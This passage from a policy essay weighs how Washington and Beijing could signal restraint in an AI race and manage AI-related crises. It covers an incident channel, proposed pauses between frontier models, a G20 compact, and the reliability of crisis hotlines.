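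By Kydd's test, the AI dialogue offers almost no reassurance about either government's aims. A government planning a bid for dominance could attend every session, exchange testing methods and endorse human control, since it would want to control its own superintelligence. The incident channel could still prevent a war over an accident. But Bessent described it as a way to give warning of serious incidents, and nothing made public obliges either government to answer questions about suspected sabotage. The channel also grew out of trade talks, and if economic officials run it, they will need a fast connection to the military and intelligence officials who would decide whether to retaliate.

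### Slowing down as a signal

Some AI companies have proposed steps that would set a racing state back more. In November 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If the United States led China by six months, one such wait would use up a third to a half of the lead. A government planning a bid for dominance would strongly oppose that rule, so passing it into law would give Beijing some evidence that Washington had no such plan, provided Beijing could check that the labs obeyed. The law would reassure Beijing much less if Washington exempted its own projects or applied it only after securing a longer lead. The limits on AI capability that OpenAI's leaders proposed that month have the same weakness.

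Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 to adopt a "Manchester Compact" in 2027, covering human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. Breaking a promise to the whole G20 would be more embarrassing than breaking a private one between two rivals. The G20 also includes Russia. But Burnham would have to persuade an American president who opposes global rules and a Chinese government that prefers the United Nations.

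### What if nobody answers?

China has often failed to answer American calls in a crisis. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, the American ambassador could not reach senior Chinese officials for many hours. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister refused a call from his American counterpart. Kurt Campbell, then the White House's senior official for Asia, complained in 2021 that the hotline had rung for hours in an empty room.

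One explanation is that Chinese officials cannot speak until their leaders have settled on a position. Another is that Beijing thinks a reliable hotline would encourage American forces to take more risks near China, because they could expect to resolve any accident by phone. Similarly, if China thought that uncertainty about its reaction was slowing American AI labs, it might prefer to keep Washington uncertain.

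Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* that contact should become routine before an emergency. Officials who exchange minor reports every week would be more likely to read an urgent one, and they would already know whom to ask about it. Unlike a demand for an explanation, a warning about one's own runaway agent lets the rival start disconnecting computers before its leaders have decided what to say.

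Even an unreliable channel could be worth having. In the earlier example, each covert attack had a 4.5% chance of leading to open fighting. If the other side answered 40% of the time, and an answer halved that chance, the average risk per attack would fall to 3.6%. Over ten attacks, the chance of open fighting would fall from 37% to 31%. This benefit could disappear if governments took more risks because they relied on the channel, or if a victim treated silence as an admission of guilt.

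A hotline like the one set up in 1963 could partly solve this problem. Written messages give the other government time to consult its leaders, and regular tests show that the equipment works and someone is on duty. Washington and Beijing could also agree that the duty officer will acknowledge every message within an hour and that a substantive answer will follow within a day. An American president who asked Beijing about a wrecked training run would then know that the question had been received and that several hours without an answer were normal.
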